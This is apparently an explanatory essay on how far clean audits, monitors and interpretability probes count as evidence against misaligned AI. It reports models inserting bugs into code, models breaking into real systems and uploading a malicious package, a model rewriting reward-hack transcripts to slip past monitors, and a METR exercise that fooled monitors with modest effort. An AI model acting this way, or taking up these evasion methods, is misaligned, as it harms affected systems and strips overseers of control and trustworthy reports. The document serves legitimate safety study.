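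Google DeepMind researchers proposed a similar argument in 2025, called a scheming inability safety case. They wrote five tests of a model's ability to get around oversight and eleven of its ability to reason about its own situation, and argued that a model that fails them is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. An inability argument holds whether or not the model has a hidden goal, so it doesn't depend on a deception detector staying silent. It does require that failing the tests shows real inability, and it will no longer apply when models start to pass.

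### Misalignment that audits are less likely to find

Anthropic gives its clean audits different weight for different kinds of flaw. In the April update, it distinguishes coherent misalignment, which affects most of what a model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. It suggests measuring coherence as the share of possible inputs that would set off misaligned computation, which is close to what an auditor needs to estimate how likely tests are to trigger a flaw. A coherent flaw is active in most tests, so a null result can be strong evidence against it, but a narrow flaw may stay inactive in every test. For narrow flaws, Anthropic relies more on monitoring real use.

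Anthropic has also tested its audits on deliberately misaligned models, in four exercises as of April. The model in the most recent exercise inserted bugs into code, but only after it had been used across several sessions that shared the same memory file. The audit didn't detect this behavior, which Anthropic describes as consistent with its view that audits may not find behavior that occurs rarely or never in the situations they cover. That is true, and it is a reason to give a clean audit less weight against flaws of this kind. Anthropic argues that a real model with the same flaw would currently do no harm inside the company, because people there don't use memory files in that way, but a new tool or way of working could change that.

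The April update gives measured detection rates for Anthropic's training monitors. When tested on examples of known problems, the monitors reliably detected every dataset known to cause broader misalignment and about 90 percent of the reward hacks. Mythos Preview then rewrote transcripts of reliably detected hacks to make them harder to spot. After up to ten rounds with access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40 percent of the hacks fell below the level that would have counted as a severe issue. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically adversarial, since it doesn't train its models against these monitors. Still, a reader can use the figures to judge how much weight to give a monitor that flags nothing, in both easy and hard conditions. The update gives no such figures for the readings of internals, which Anthropic mentions only as additional reassurance.

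Anthropic has been fairly consistent about not relying entirely on an absence of evidence. In its 2025 pilot sabotage report, it was moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. It did not consider those two points sufficient on their own, so it also examined each route to serious harm separately.

### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

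In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to the cybersecurity incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. 凤凰网 reports the stated reason as greater overall uncertainty about how models behave in cybersecurity settings. These explanations fit together because earlier audits had given no warning of such failures.

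The incidents also exposed a gap in the argument from covert capabilities. In September, Anthropic published a fuller investigation that tested whether its monitors would have caught them. Its new monitors that read written reasoning for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness would have missed the worst incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. The monitor accepted this reasoning. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had tried to evade oversight. So a monitor can fail to flag a serious problem even when a model isn't trying to hide anything, and the first claim in the August report covers only *intentional* undermining of oversight. Live blocking monitors, however, caught this kind of behavior reliably, and the classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all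 three incidents that Anthropic studied closely.

Anthropic's investigation relied mainly on the models' actions and written reasoning, and readings of their internals played a modest part. Those readings "weakly" suggested that some of what Mythos 5 said was inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than it had internally. Anthropic also edited the evidence in the Mythos 5 transcript and reran the model from that point. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had said that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said.

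### Outside reviews

METR has reviewed several of these reports, with different levels of access. It saw both redacted and unredacted drafts of the 2025 pilot report (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found that the evidence was generally represented clearly but that more analysis would help in some places.

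The August report got a lighter review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. The reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. Without that disclosure, readers couldn't tell whether a criticism was missing because nobody made it or because Anthropic removed it. Reviewers who work only from a report can check its reasoning, but not whether the audits behind it overlooked something.

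METR also tested the monitoring directly by having a researcher spend weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR (2026) adds that monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and concludes that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. A monitor that raises no alarm is therefore reassuring mainly because models still have to do their difficult planning in text that the monitor can read. If models learned to plan without writing anything down, the absence of an alarm would be much weaker evidence.

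### Can interpretability become a reliable test?

In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much more ambitious role for interpretability. He compared the goal to a brain scan that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also argued that it should serve as an independent check on training, much as researchers test a model on examples held out of its training data.

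For silence to count, an inspection needs high sensitivity, meaning a high probability of revealing problems. "Most" could still cover a wide range of detection rates. If the probability of a serious problem is 20 percent before a scan with a 1 percent false positive rate, a clean result lowers it to about 9 percent when the scan catches 60 percent of problems, and to about 1 percent when it catches 95 percent.

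Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 post that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Current tools miss some concepts and leave part of a model's activity unexplained, so researchers who find no deception can't tell whether there is none or whether they missed it. He still considers interpretability useful. He expects both it and behavioral tests to be fallible, and recommends using them together because they may fail in different ways. On this view, it is valuable to see a safety-relevant feature fire, but its silence is only modest evidence, to be weighed with other results.

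Amodei was describing a goal and Nanda was making a forecast, so they disagree less than they may seem to. For hidden goals, the evidence so far supports Nanda's forecast, since even the largest probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues detected a median of only 40 percent of their model organisms' lies. Amodei's goal looks more realistic for narrower questions such as political censorship, where the same probe detected at least 86 percent of blatantly false answers from all but the smallest Qwen models.

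Hollinsworth and colleagues are cautious about relying on probes in ambitious pre-release audits, because a model may have a harmful persona that the audit never activates. More accurate probes wouldn't solve that problem.
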